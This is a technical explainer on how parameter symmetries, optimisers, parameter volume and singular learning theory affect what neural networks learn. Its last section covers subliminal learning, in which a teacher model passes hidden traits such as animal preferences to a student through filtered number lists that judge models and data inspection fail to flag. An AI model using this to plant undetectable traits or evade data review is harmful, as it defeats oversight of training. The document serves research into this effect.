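Two networks that differ only by a swap of hidden units will continue to behave alike if they receive the same gradient training. The proof applies to any orthogonal symmetry, meaning a linear symmetry that preserves lengths and angles in parameter space.

Let the matrix Q be a linear symmetry, so that the networks with parameters θ and Qθ behave identically and L(Qθ) = L(θ) for every θ. Differentiating both sides gives

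Qᵀ∇L(Qθ) = ∇L(θ), so ∇L(Qθ) = (Qᵀ)⁻¹∇L(θ)

If Q is orthogonal, (Qᵀ)⁻¹ = Q. One gradient step from Qθ then leads to

Qθ − ηQ∇L(θ) = Q(θ − η∇L(θ))

This equals Q applied to the result of a step from θ, so the two networks still behave identically after the step. The same argument applies to each later step, as long as both networks see the same data in the same order.

In the small network, reversing the sign of all three parameters is an orthogonal symmetry, so networks starting from (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1) will always learn the same things. Rotating a head's queries and keys together is also an orthogonal symmetry. When the queries have length 128, these rotations account for 8,128 of the 16,384 redundant dimensions, so about half of that redundancy makes no difference to plain gradient training.

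Rescaling is not orthogonal. If Q multiplies a by t and divides b and c by t, then (Qᵀ)⁻¹ is Q⁻¹ instead of Q, and the step leads to

Qθ − ηQ⁻¹∇L(θ) = Q(θ − ηQ⁻²∇L(θ))

The rescaled network behaves as if the original had trained with step size η/t² for a and ηt² for b and c. At t = 2, the step size is a quarter of η for a and four times η for b and c. These different step sizes are why the three settings of the small network had such different side effects.

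### What changes under Adam

Most language models are trained with Adam or a variant of it rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each parameter's average recent gradient by a measure of that gradient's usual size. On the first step, every parameter with a non-zero gradient therefore moves by about the learning rate η, whatever the size of its gradient.

Scale still matters despite this, because a parameter that is twice as large would have to move twice as far for the rescaled network to keep matching the original, and Adam moves it the same distance. When the small network trains on task 1 alone, a and b each rise by η, so to first order the first answer rises by η(a + b) and the second by ηc.

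| Setting (a, b, c) | Rise in task 2 per 0.1 rise in task 1, plain gradient | The same, first Adam step |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| (2, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| (0.5, 2, 2) | 0.094 | 0.080 |

Under Adam, the largest side effect is 4 times the smallest, compared with 16 times under plain gradient steps. For a setting (t, 1/t, 1/t), the ratio of the side effect to the intended change is 1/(1 + t²) under Adam and 1/(1 + t⁴) under plain gradient steps.

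*Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) proves that if two equivalent transformers differ in the scale of their parameters, no standard optimiser keeps them equivalent when both use the same learning rate. Kim also shows that to keep them equivalent under AdamW, a variant of Adam that shrinks parameters slightly at each step, a parameter that is t times larger needs a learning rate t times larger, and its shrinkage rate and a small stabilising constant in Adam's formula must be t times smaller. Only someone who already knew the scales could make these adjustments.

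Some orthogonal symmetries also affect training under Adam. Adam treats each parameter separately, so swapping parameters or changing their signs doesn't change what the model learns, but rotating them can. If two parameters have gradients of 1 and 0, the first Adam step has length η. After a 45-degree rotation, both gradients are 0.71 in size and the step has length 1.41η. Rotating queries and keys can therefore change what the model learns under Adam, though it would make no difference under plain gradient steps.

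### A hidden quantity that training preserves

In the small network, gradient training with infinitely small steps keeps a² − b² − c² constant. Its value is −1 at (1, 1, 1), 3.5 at (2, 0.5, 0.5) and −7.75 at (0.5, 2, 2).

The symmetry explains why. A tiny rescaling moves the parameters in the direction (a, −b, −c) and leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component in that direction. Training follows the gradient, which means that the rates of change of the parameters satisfy

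a(da/dt) − b(db/dt) − c(dc/dt) = 0

where t now stands for time. The left side is half the rate of change of a² − b² − c², so that quantity stays constant whatever the targets are and whichever task the network trains on.

Suppose all three networks train on both tasks until they answer 2 to each. Their behaviour is identical before and after this training, but the difference between them remains. If a developer then trains them on task 1 alone, the side effects differ again.

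| Starting setting | a² − b² − c² throughout | Side effect when both answers are 1 | Side effect when both answers are 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | −1 | 0.050 | 0.042 |
| (2, 0.5, 0.5) | 3.5 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| (0.5, 2, 2) | −7.75 | 0.094 | 0.082 |

The side effect is again the rise in the task 2 answer when one small gradient step raises the task 1 answer by 0.1. No test of the untrained networks could have found the difference, but it affects every later step.

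A forecaster would need only this one number in addition to behaviour. If C is the value of a² − b² − c² and the current answers are f₁ and f₂, then

a² = [C + √(C² + 4(f₁² + f₂²))]/2

This determines the value of a, except for its sign, which makes no difference, and b and c follow from the answers. Someone who looked inside the network once, before training, could then calculate the kernel at every later moment from behaviour and C.

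Larger networks have many such quantities. In a ReLU network without biases, each hidden unit has one, the sum of its squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights. *Keep the Momentum* (2024) gives the general formulas for linear and ReLU networks and traces them to work from 2018 and 2019. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) shows that no quantity independent of the known ones stays constant for every dataset. It also shows that in certain settings the known quantities make it possible to describe training with fewer variables, as C does for the small network. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) finds similar quantities for the building blocks of transformers, most linked to symmetries.

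Real training preserves these quantities only approximately. With a step size of 0.05 and a slope of −1, one plain gradient step on task 1 changes C at (2, 0.5, 0.5) from 3.5 to 3.491. A first Adam step with the same step size changes it to 3.65. Morrow notes that plain gradients don't point along directions that leave the function unchanged, but optimisers with momentum can move along them.

Weight decay, which shrinks every parameter in proportion to its size, can gradually remove the difference. If it acts at rate λ alongside plain gradient training, C shrinks towards zero as e^(−2λt). A long training run may therefore make the three networks alike in their parameters as well as their behaviour, but a short round of fine-tuning with weak decay will leave most of the difference.

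### How much this matters in real models

Kim interrupted the training of a transformer with 123.8 million parameters, rescaled pairs of its matrices and then resumed training. The rescaling barely changed the model's loss at the restart, but by the end of training it had raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 3.78 ± 0.42 compared with an unedited run. When Kim periodically rebalanced the matrices after the rescaling, the final perplexity was within 0.02 of the unedited run's. The harm therefore came from the matrices' scales, which no test of outputs at the restart could have revealed.

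Kim imposed that imbalance on purpose. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim also measured the imbalance in eight public models and found that equalising the paired matrices would mean multiplying one of each pair by between 0.837 and 1.077 and dividing the other by the same number. Under plain gradient training, even 0.837 would be equivalent to changing the step size by a factor of 1.43 for one matrix and 0.70 for the other, far less than the factors of 4 and 1/4 between (1, 1, 1) and (2, 0.5, 0.5). Rebalancing also left perplexity nearly unchanged in transformers on which Kim had imposed no imbalance. Scale differences that arise naturally may therefore have little effect on how well a model learns its main task. But perplexity is averaged over a lot of text, so it might not show changes in particular side effects.

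Larger differences can arise when someone edits a finished model. Some compression methods begin by rescaling or rotating the weights in ways that leave the outputs unchanged. At this stage, the edited model and the original perform equally well on every test, but fine-tuning them may produce different results.

Low-rank adapters have the same redundancy, because only the product of the two thin matrices B and A affects the model. Multiplying B by t and dividing A by t preserves this product. But in the next gradient step, the part of the product's change that comes from training A is multiplied by t², and the part that comes from training B is divided by t².

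Parameter differences that don't affect predictions can also matter outside training, for example in pruning, which removes parts of a network. Kim rescaled the attention heads of an ELECTRA language model that classifies the sentiment of sentences, without changing any of its predictions. Kim then pruned both versions with a common kind of rule that removes the heads with the smallest gradients. The selected heads differed in 4 of 22 cases, and the pruned models scored 50.92 and 94.84 per cent. This was the largest effect in 14 such comparisons, so it is not evidence of what usually happens.

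### Models that match only on the test

The networks compared so far agree on every input, but no evaluator can test a language model on every input. Models that appear identical on a finite test may still differ on untested inputs, or differ on the tested inputs by too little to measure.

A ReLU network that computes max(0, x) and another that computes max(0, x) + 5 × max(0, x − 10) agree on every input up to 10. At x = 12, the first outputs 12 and the second outputs 22. Suppose a developer tests and trains both only on inputs below 10. The extra unit stays switched off, so its parameters have zero gradient and training never changes them. If the networks are otherwise identical, they learn in the same way, and an evaluator who forecasts from behaviour will be right about the training but wrong about what the trained network does at 12.

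With rescaling it is the other way round, since the networks agree everywhere before training and differ afterwards.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that models in practical systems could perform equally well on the standard test set but differ when conditions changed in ways the test set did not cover. Such a test set is not enough to predict which of these models a training run will produce.

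Even on well-chosen inputs, measurement error can hide a difference that is identifiable according to the theorems. Konda examined attention networks whose query and key matrices are close to zero. In a softmax network with three layers and 96 parameters, 44 independent directions of parameter change have no effect on the outputs. The other 52 affect them, but Konda detected only 40 of these at standard numerical precision.

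In another experiment, Konda estimated one parameter from a single noisy output, assuming all the others were known. The typical error was 0.5 per cent with noise of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, and 131 per cent with noise of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. An evaluator who can only sample a model's answers faces far more noise than this, because estimating a probability near one half with an error of 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ would take about ten trillion samples.

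Konda chose conditions that make detection difficult, and says more study is needed to learn how common such weak effects are in trained networks. Weak effects may also matter less for plain gradient descent than for testing. A parameter that hardly affects the outputs on some inputs gets a tiny gradient from training on those inputs, so it hardly moves. Adam can move it as far as any other parameter, unless its gradient is too small compared with Adam's stabilising constant. Once the parameter has moved that far, its effect on other inputs may become large enough to notice.

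## How much of parameter space each behaviour occupies

Training data rarely determine how a network will behave on every input. When several behaviours fit the data equally well, they get the same score, so a forecaster can't use the scores to tell which one training will produce. One proposal is that training usually finds the behaviour that takes up the most parameter space.

The parameter volume of a behaviour f is the share of parameter space, under a stated distribution, whose settings produce f. It equals the probability P(f) that randomly drawn parameters behave as f:

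P(f) = ∫ 1[M(θ) = f] p(θ) dθ

M maps parameters to behaviours, p(θ) is the distribution over parameters, and 1[M(θ) = f] is 1 if the parameters θ produce behaviour f and 0 otherwise. Researchers usually take p(θ) to be the distribution used to initialise the network.

Suppose each parameter of the three-parameter network is 0 or 1 with equal probability, which gives eight equally likely settings.

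| Answers (ab, ac) | Settings that produce them | P(f) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5 | 5/8 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1/8 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1/8 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1/8 |

If the training data require only that the answer to task 1 be 0, then (0, 0) and (0, 1) both fit. A learner that draws settings at random until one fits will find (0, 0) with probability 5/6. In general, if a behaviour f fits the data S, such a learner finds it with probability P(f)/P(S), where P(S) is the total volume of all the behaviours that fit. This is the Bayesian probability of f given the data.

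The share of parameter space each behaviour occupies depends on the distribution over parameters. If each parameter is −1 or 1 instead, four behaviours are possible, each with probability 1/4.

### Simple behaviours and the bound

Valle Pérez and colleagues argued that volume in neural networks strongly favours simple functions. They used a bound that Dingle and co-workers had derived for a wide class of input–output maps:

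P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

K̃(f) approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of f, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Nobody can compute the exact value, so researchers use substitutes such as the compressed length of a list of the function's outputs. The constants a and b depend on the map but not on f. If a is 1, ten extra bits of complexity lower the upper bound on P(f) by a factor of about 1,000.

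The bound depends on five conditions. The map must be much simpler to describe than its typical outputs, it must be non-linear, and it must have far more inputs (here, parameter settings) than outputs (here, functions). The number of possible functions must also be large. Finally, the map must not mainly produce pseudorandom outputs, such as the digits of π, which look complex to a compression program although a short program can generate them. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that neural networks meet these conditions, but describe the last as the least understood.

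They tested the idea on a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 units and a single yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. In ten billion random parameter settings, some functions came up repeatedly, and all the common ones had low complexity. If all functions were equally likely, there would almost certainly have been no repeats. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7r), which puts the most common one at about 1 per cent. If this pattern held for every function, the probabilities would span 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws can confirm only about the first ten of those orders.

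The bound only limits how probable a function can be, so it doesn't by itself show that a map is biased. A map that gave all N functions the same probability would also satisfy it if the bound for the most complex function were at least 1/N. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge this. Their argument predicts what form a bias will take if there is one, and the evidence that it exists came from the sampling.

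*Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proved that the bias exists for one very simple network, a perceptron that outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its n binary inputs is positive and 0 otherwise. If the distribution of the weights is symmetric about zero, the number of input combinations for which the perceptron outputs 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. This is because, once the sizes of the weights are fixed, each of the 2ⁿ ways of choosing their signs gives a different number. With two inputs, for example, the weights (−3, −1), (−3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 1) produce an output of 1 for zero, one, two and three combinations respectively.

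Only one function returns 0 for every input, whereas many functions return 1 for about half of the inputs and share their probability. With seven input bits, the function that always returns 0 has probability 1/128. Mingard and colleagues proved that adding ReLU layers strengthens this bias towards functions that return the same value for most inputs, at least for infinitely wide networks.

### Comparing gradient training with random draws

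Developers train networks by gradient descent rather than by drawing parameters at random. The usual form is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small random batch of examples at each step. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) therefore compared P(f)/P(S) with the results of SGD.

In the main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection. They did this a million times from different random starting parameters and stopped each run once the network got every training image right. They recorded how each network labelled the same 100 test images, and counted two networks as having the same function if all 100 labels matched.

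Drawing parameters at random would almost never produce a network that fits 10,000 images. The Bayesian side of the comparison therefore used a Gaussian process, which describes the outputs of an infinitely wide network with random parameters. It relied on a million functions drawn from that process after conditioning on the training data.

There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images as even or odd, but the same few tens of labellings made up 90 per cent of the probability under both SGD and the Gaussian process. The two probabilities for a common labelling usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Average test error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues also found correlations, some looser, using other training algorithms, including Adam, and on datasets of clothing images, film reviews and ionosphere measurements.

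The agreement largely broke down when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20 per cent of the training labels. The functions that both methods found then made up 99.3 per cent of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3 per cent of the trained networks' results. They suggest that volume predicts the outcome of training well only when differences in volume are big enough to outweigh everything else that affects the outcome. If so, volume does little to predict which of two behaviours of similar volume training will produce. A factor of ten is small on a scale of 10³⁰, but it could mean that a behaviour with a predicted chance of 1 per cent turns up in 10 per cent of runs.

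It isn't obvious why gradient descent should behave like random sampling of parameters. Mingard and colleagues compare it to evolution, which also searches step by step. Many RNA sequences fold into the same shape, and the shapes that random sequences produce most often tend to be the ones evolution reaches first. On this account, training can arrive at a common behaviour rather than a rare one even if the common one is no better, because the search is more likely to find it.

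### The volume hypothesis since 2024

Later researchers have mostly argued about a related claim called the volume hypothesis. It holds that among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that do well on new data occupy far more volume than those that do badly. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes two recent tests with opposite results. Peleg and Hein drew parameters at random until the network fitted the data, and the resulting networks did worse on new data than networks trained by SGD. Yang and co-workers estimated volumes with methods from molecular dynamics and found that the typical network that fitted the data often did at least as well on new data as one trained by SGD.

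Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training examples, because random guessing soon takes too long with more, whereas Yang and co-workers had used many more. Pakman and colleagues suspected that this difference explained the conflicting results. They studied networks of 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either −1 or 1, and estimated how many settings of the weights gave each combination of training and test accuracy. Their algorithm, which took three weeks in some runs, moves between settings by flipping a few weights at a time and adds a penalty for returning to combinations it has already visited often. They estimated how common each combination is from the penalties needed to make the algorithm visit all of them equally often.

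Here are the test accuracies for their basic network on MNIST.

| Training images | Typical network that fits them | Full-batch gradient descent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 points |

The gap generally shrank as the data grew, which supports their explanation. But with 600 images it was still between 5 and 14 points across three network designs and two datasets, so an estimate from volume alone would have understated how well the trained networks did. Language models are also trained on far more data than 600 images, and ordinary networks have continuous weights.

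Whether the volume hypothesis holds also depends on the network's width and depth. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network, and proves that the hypothesis fails when the network is wide enough relative to its depth and holds when it is deep enough relative to its width.

Mingard and colleagues' method of counting functions cannot be used on language models. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) instead estimates the volume around one trained model. For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, this is the probability that parameters drawn at random from the starting distribution would fall near the trained ones and give nearly the same output probabilities, with a divergence of at most 0.01 nats.

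The volume of a single region can differ greatly from P(f), which adds up every region of parameter space that produces the behaviour. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports that networks trained on deliberately wrong labels sit in much smaller regions than normally trained ones, as the volume hypothesis predicts. It points out that training could miss some unusually large regions, because many small regions can together take up more volume than one large one.

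### Trading fit against volume

The behaviours compared so far fit the training data equally well. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, also covers solutions that fit slightly less well but have more volume around them. It describes a Bayesian learner that weights every parameter setting by its prior probability and by how well it fits n training examples. The total weight of the region around a solution is about e^(−F), where F is the free energy:

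F ≈ nL + λ log n

L is the solution's average loss per example, log is the natural logarithm, and λ is the learning coefficient. The learner favours the region with the lower free energy.

λ comes from the volume of settings around a solution that have loss at most ε higher than the solution's own. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ. With n examples, a setting fits noticeably worse if its loss is more than about 1/n higher, so the volume of settings that fit about equally well is roughly (1/n)^λ. Multiplying this volume by e^(−nL), the weight for fit, and taking minus the logarithm gives the formula. A low λ therefore means that many nearby settings fit about equally well.

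*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) explains that λ is d/2 if the data determine all d parameters, and that every direction the data leave free lowers it. The small network has three parameters. When it has learned to output 1 on both tasks, it has one free direction, along the curve of equivalent settings, so λ is 1 instead of 1.5.

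If the right answer to both tasks is 0, there are two kinds of solution. When a is 0, b and c are free and λ is 0.5. When b and c are 0 and a isn't, only a is free and λ is 1. The Bayesian learner favours the solutions where a is 0, which also accounted for four of the five settings that produced (0, 0) in the earlier count.

Now suppose solution A has a loss 0.001 higher than solution B, but its λ is lower by 30.

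| Examples n | Penalty for A's higher loss, 0.001n | Advantage of A's lower λ, 30 log n | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 276 | A |
| 100,000 | 100 | 345 | A |
| 386,000 | 386 | 386 | Neither |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 414 | B |

The Bayesian learner prefers A until it has seen about 386,000 examples, and B afterwards. The switch is abrupt, since another 5,000 examples make the odds about 100 to 1 in favour of B. However, the formula leaves out smaller terms, and if these favoured A by 10, the switch would come about 11,000 examples later.

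If the losses are exactly equal, Bayesian inference favours the solution with the lower λ, however much data there is. *Patterning* (2026) describes this as a preference for simpler solutions, with λ as the measure of simplicity.

Gradient training may still not switch from A to B at 386,000 examples, or at all, because the formula doesn't account for where training starts or how long it lasts. A run that has settled at A may have no downhill path to B. Noise from random batches can make SGD resemble a Bayesian sampler, but Mingard and colleagues note that SGD doesn't converge exactly to the Bayesian distribution, because the noise is stronger in some directions than in others. They also usually stopped training as soon as the network fitted the data, long before it could have explored all the alternatives.

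Researchers can still measure λ around the solution that gradient training finds. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) describes the method for transformers. A noisy form of gradient training starts from the trained parameters and moves through nearby settings, while a penalty keeps it close to the start. The estimate of λ is proportional to the average loss over these settings minus the loss at the start. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* notes that λ can be measured automatically throughout training, but that a change in λ doesn't identify which of the model's computations has changed.

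### Does volume rescue prediction from behaviour?

Arguably, a behavioural forecast lacked only a prior probability for each behaviour, and volume supplies it. With a table of these priors, P(f), a forecaster could rule out the behaviours that don't fit the training data, rank the rest and predict how the trained network will act on untested inputs without seeing its parameters. One objection is that the table comes from the parameter-to-behaviour map, so the forecaster still needs to know that map.

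The sceptic is right, but when training starts from random parameters, the forecaster needs only the network's design and the distribution of those parameters, as with the kernel of an infinitely wide network. The forecaster doesn't need the values that training ends up with. It might even be possible to do without the table and predict the simplest behaviour that fits the training data. That is riskier, because a simple behaviour can occupy far less of parameter space than the upper bound allows, and measures of complexity don't always agree about which behaviour is simplest.

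Even a perfect table of how much parameter space each behaviour occupies would not predict the side effects of training. The settings (1, 1, 1), (2, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 2, 2) produce the same behaviour, so they share the same P(f). They also have the same λ, because a smooth, reversible change of coordinates doesn't affect it. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) attributes this result to Lau and co-workers. Yet across the three settings, the largest side effect of a gradient step on task 1 is 16 times the smallest.

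### Fine-tuning starts from one trained point

A more serious objection to relying on volume arises when developers fine-tune an existing language model, because fine-tuning starts from one trained setting of the parameters and usually stays near it. Training may therefore reach a behaviour that occupies little of parameter space but is close to that setting, and miss one that occupies much more but is farther away.

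Suppose a developer trains the small network on task 1 until it answers 2. If the forecaster considers every setting with ab = 2 and assumes a distribution symmetric about zero, the answer to task 2 is as likely to be negative as positive. This forecast is the same for all three starting settings and doesn't help predict the answer from any of them.

A better forecast uses the volume near the starting setting. The forecaster adds a little random noise to a, b and c many times and keeps only the rare results with ab = 2. If the noise is small enough, nearly all the results kept are close to the nearest setting that gives the right answer.

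| Starting setting | Task 2 answer after gradient training | Typical task 2 answer among nearby settings with ab = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (2, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.07 | 1.09 |
| (0.5, 2, 2) | 1.86 | 1.84 |

Local volume predicts very well here, but the forecaster had to know the starting parameters, or at least be able to add noise to them. The sceptic's point is therefore stronger for fine-tuning.

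Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured something similar in language models. They added random noise to all the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and counted how often a model's score on a task improved by a given margin. The share of perturbations that achieved this rose with model size. They then fine-tuned models by testing thousands of noisy copies, keeping the best 50 and combining their answers by vote. This mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies with the same amount of training computation.

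Much of that success came from the vote. On Countdown puzzles, a model with 7 billion parameters reached 70 per cent accuracy with 2,000 guesses and 50 votes, but the standard methods reached about 79 per cent with voting. Some of the improvement was also superficial. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 19.0 percentage points of one model's gain came from putting answers in the required format and 12.3 from solving more problems. Guessing from untrained weights got almost nothing right, which supports the objection that volumes under the starting distribution are a poor guide to fine-tuning.

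*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search with 300 perturbations at several noise levels and tested the best 20 on fresh questions. It found versions that did better on GSM8K for 12 of 18 models. Across 72 model-behaviour pairs, successful perturbations were more common when a larger region of weights brought out the behaviour, with a rank correlation of 0.43. The search succeeded for none of the pairs in the smallest quarter of regions and for 17 per cent of those in the largest quarter. Volume near the trained weights therefore affects what random search finds, though the correlation leaves much of the variation unexplained.

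Gradient fine-tuning may select differently among the nearby solutions than guesswork does. Gan and Isola found that perturbations that improved one task often made others worse, so two solutions with the same score on the training task can have different side effects. They compared the scores that guesswork and gradient training achieved, but not how often each method produced a particular combination of side effects. That comparison would be the fine-tuning equivalent of the one Mingard and colleagues made with digits.

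## Traits passed on through unrelated training data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and co-workers showed that fine-tuning a model on lists of numbers can change its favourite animal, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in 2026. Most people would start forecasting the side effects of fine-tuning by reading the training data, but lists of numbers wouldn't seem likely to have this effect.

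*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure that most later studies follow. The teacher is a language model whose system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) begins "You love cats". The experimenters ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers and discard answers containing anything except numbers and separators. The student is a copy of the same model without the cat prompt. After fine-tuning on thousands of the remaining lists, it names the cat as its favourite animal more often than before.

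Training a model on numbers might shift its preferences regardless of where the numbers came from. Cloud and co-workers therefore also collected numbers from the model without the cat prompt, to train a student as a control.

The effect can be large, but it is erratic. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters named the wolf in 8.9 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning and in 50.4 per cent after training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves. The higher figure came from the best setting they tried with Qwen's default system prompt. The same procedure had no effect for dolphins.

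Reading the data more carefully doesn't help much in detecting the trait. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, recount that Cloud and co-workers asked other language models to judge the number lists, and also put the lists in a model's prompt as examples. Neither method detected the preference. Fine-tuning on the lists didn't pass on the preference when teacher and student came from independently initialised models, which suggested that the signal depended on the teacher and student sharing something in their parameters.

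### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and co-workers proved a theorem for a teacher and a student that start from the same parameters θ₀. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out its core in a few lines. Let Δ be the small change that training made to the teacher's parameters. Let J be the matrix of derivatives, at θ₀, of the outputs that the student will copy. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce half the squared difference, its parameters change by

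εJᵀJΔ

where ε is the step size. To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, take the inner product of this step with Δ:

εΔᵀJᵀJΔ = ε‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher. If the teacher's change was itself one gradient step on a loss L, then Δ = −η∇L(θ₀), and the student's step changes L by about −(ε/η)‖JΔ‖². The student therefore gets better at the teacher's task even if its training inputs are unrelated to that task, unless JΔ is zero, meaning that the teacher's change doesn't show in the outputs the student copies.

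The proof fails if the student starts from different parameters, where the derivatives are J′ instead of J. The inner product then becomes ε(J′Δ)·(JΔ), which can be negative even if the two models initially gave the same outputs.

The three-parameter network shows how much the size of the effect can vary. Suppose a teacher at (1, 1, 1) trains on task 2 alone until that answer rises by 0.1. Its answer to task 1 rises by 0.05 as a side effect. A student at (1, 1, 1) then trains on task 1 alone until it matches the teacher there, and its answer to task 2 rises by 0.025. It has picked up a quarter of the teacher's gain on a task it never trained on. For small changes, the shares for every pairing are:

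| Teacher starts at | Student at (1, 1, 1) | Student at (2, 0.5, 0.5) | Student at (0.5, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 25% | 3% | 47% |
| (2, 0.5, 0.5) | 3% | 0.3% | 6% |
| (0.5, 2, 2) | 47% | 6% | 89% |

All the networks give the same answers before training. When a student and teacher start with the same parameters, the share of the teacher's trait that the student picks up can't be negative, but it may be small. The student that starts at (2, 0.5, 0.5) picks up far more from a teacher that started at (0.5, 2, 2) than from a teacher that started at the student's own starting point.

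### Testing the theorem over many steps

The theorem covers only the student's first training step, while real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested training over many steps on a network with thirteen outputs, ten for the handwritten digits and three with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits through the ten. The student started from the same initial parameters as the teacher and learned to match only the teacher's three spare outputs, on images of random noise. Across 100 runs, the student classified real digits with an average accuracy of 55.3 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing.

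At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the student's gradient with the gradient that would have improved its digit classification. The two were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but they agreed slightly on 78 per cent of the steps. When the researchers removed the shared part from each step, digit accuracy fell to 10.1 per cent. The student still matched the three spare outputs just as well, so no one could tell from the training score whether it was also learning digits.

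In a more restrictive test, Zhang and Chen trained a teacher on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped, and let the student copy only the teacher's outputs for the digits. A narrow fully connected network passed on about 41 per cent of the teacher's tendency to confuse trousers and sandals, with a standard error of 16 percentage points. Convolutional networks, which process an image patch by patch, passed on practically none. The theorem is compatible with both results because it doesn't determine how much of the teacher's change will be visible in the copied outputs.

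### Transfer between different models

Cloud and co-workers failed to pass traits between independently initialised models, which, together with the theorem, suggested that a shared initialisation was necessary. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) explain the digit experiment through the kernel and call a shared initialisation a strict prerequisite in that setting. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since found that traits can pass between language models without one, though the effect is usually much smaller.

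Tang and colleagues worked mainly with versions of Pythia-160M, a small language model, that differ in their random starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. Some of the publicly released versions did not differ as their labels implied, so they trained replacements. They fine-tuned each teacher to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the", had it write lists of numbers, and trained students on 10,000 filtered lists. They measured each run's result as the probability the student gave to the teacher's animal minus the probability a matched control student gave to it.

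| Teacher and student | Share of runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and pretraining text | 37% | 2.5 points |
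| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

OLMo is another family of open language models, here with a billion parameters.

The last column describes a selected group of runs. Tang and colleagues trained students under many settings, and transfer between different models appeared in only some of them, so an average over all the runs could have hidden it. Instead, they counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did. For Pythia models that differed in both respects, they found 5,010 such students, which is strong evidence of transfer because chance alone would produce more than 586 only one time in twenty.

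A developer can't use the medians to predict the result of a new run, because they include only runs that beat the best control. The median of 0.8 points leaves out four fifths of the runs between those Pythia models, whereas only 3 per cent of runs are left out when both sides use the same model. The contrast between 35.3 and 0.8 probably understates how much a shared model matters. However, the untuned Pythia models gave these animals a probability of only about 0.1 to 1.2 per cent, so even a gain of 0.8 points can double it. One run between models that differed in both respects gained 61 points. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training that also made the student worse at ordinary text.

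A given number is the same token for two language models with similar vocabularies, and both have learned from human text how it is used. This is one plausible reason why language models can manage the transfer when the digit network couldn't, since the spare outputs of two independently initialised digit networks are unrelated mixtures of their features.

### When the student sees the teacher's probabilities

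Tang and colleagues also ran a version in which the student writes ordinary text and the teacher supplies its next-token probabilities at every position, so the student learns from the teacher's whole output distribution instead of a sample from it. Every student's preference rose relative to its control, whether or not the student and teacher shared starting weights, data order or pretraining text. Pairs with the same model had no consistent advantage. The preference also passed between models of different sizes and families in 26 of 30 pairs.

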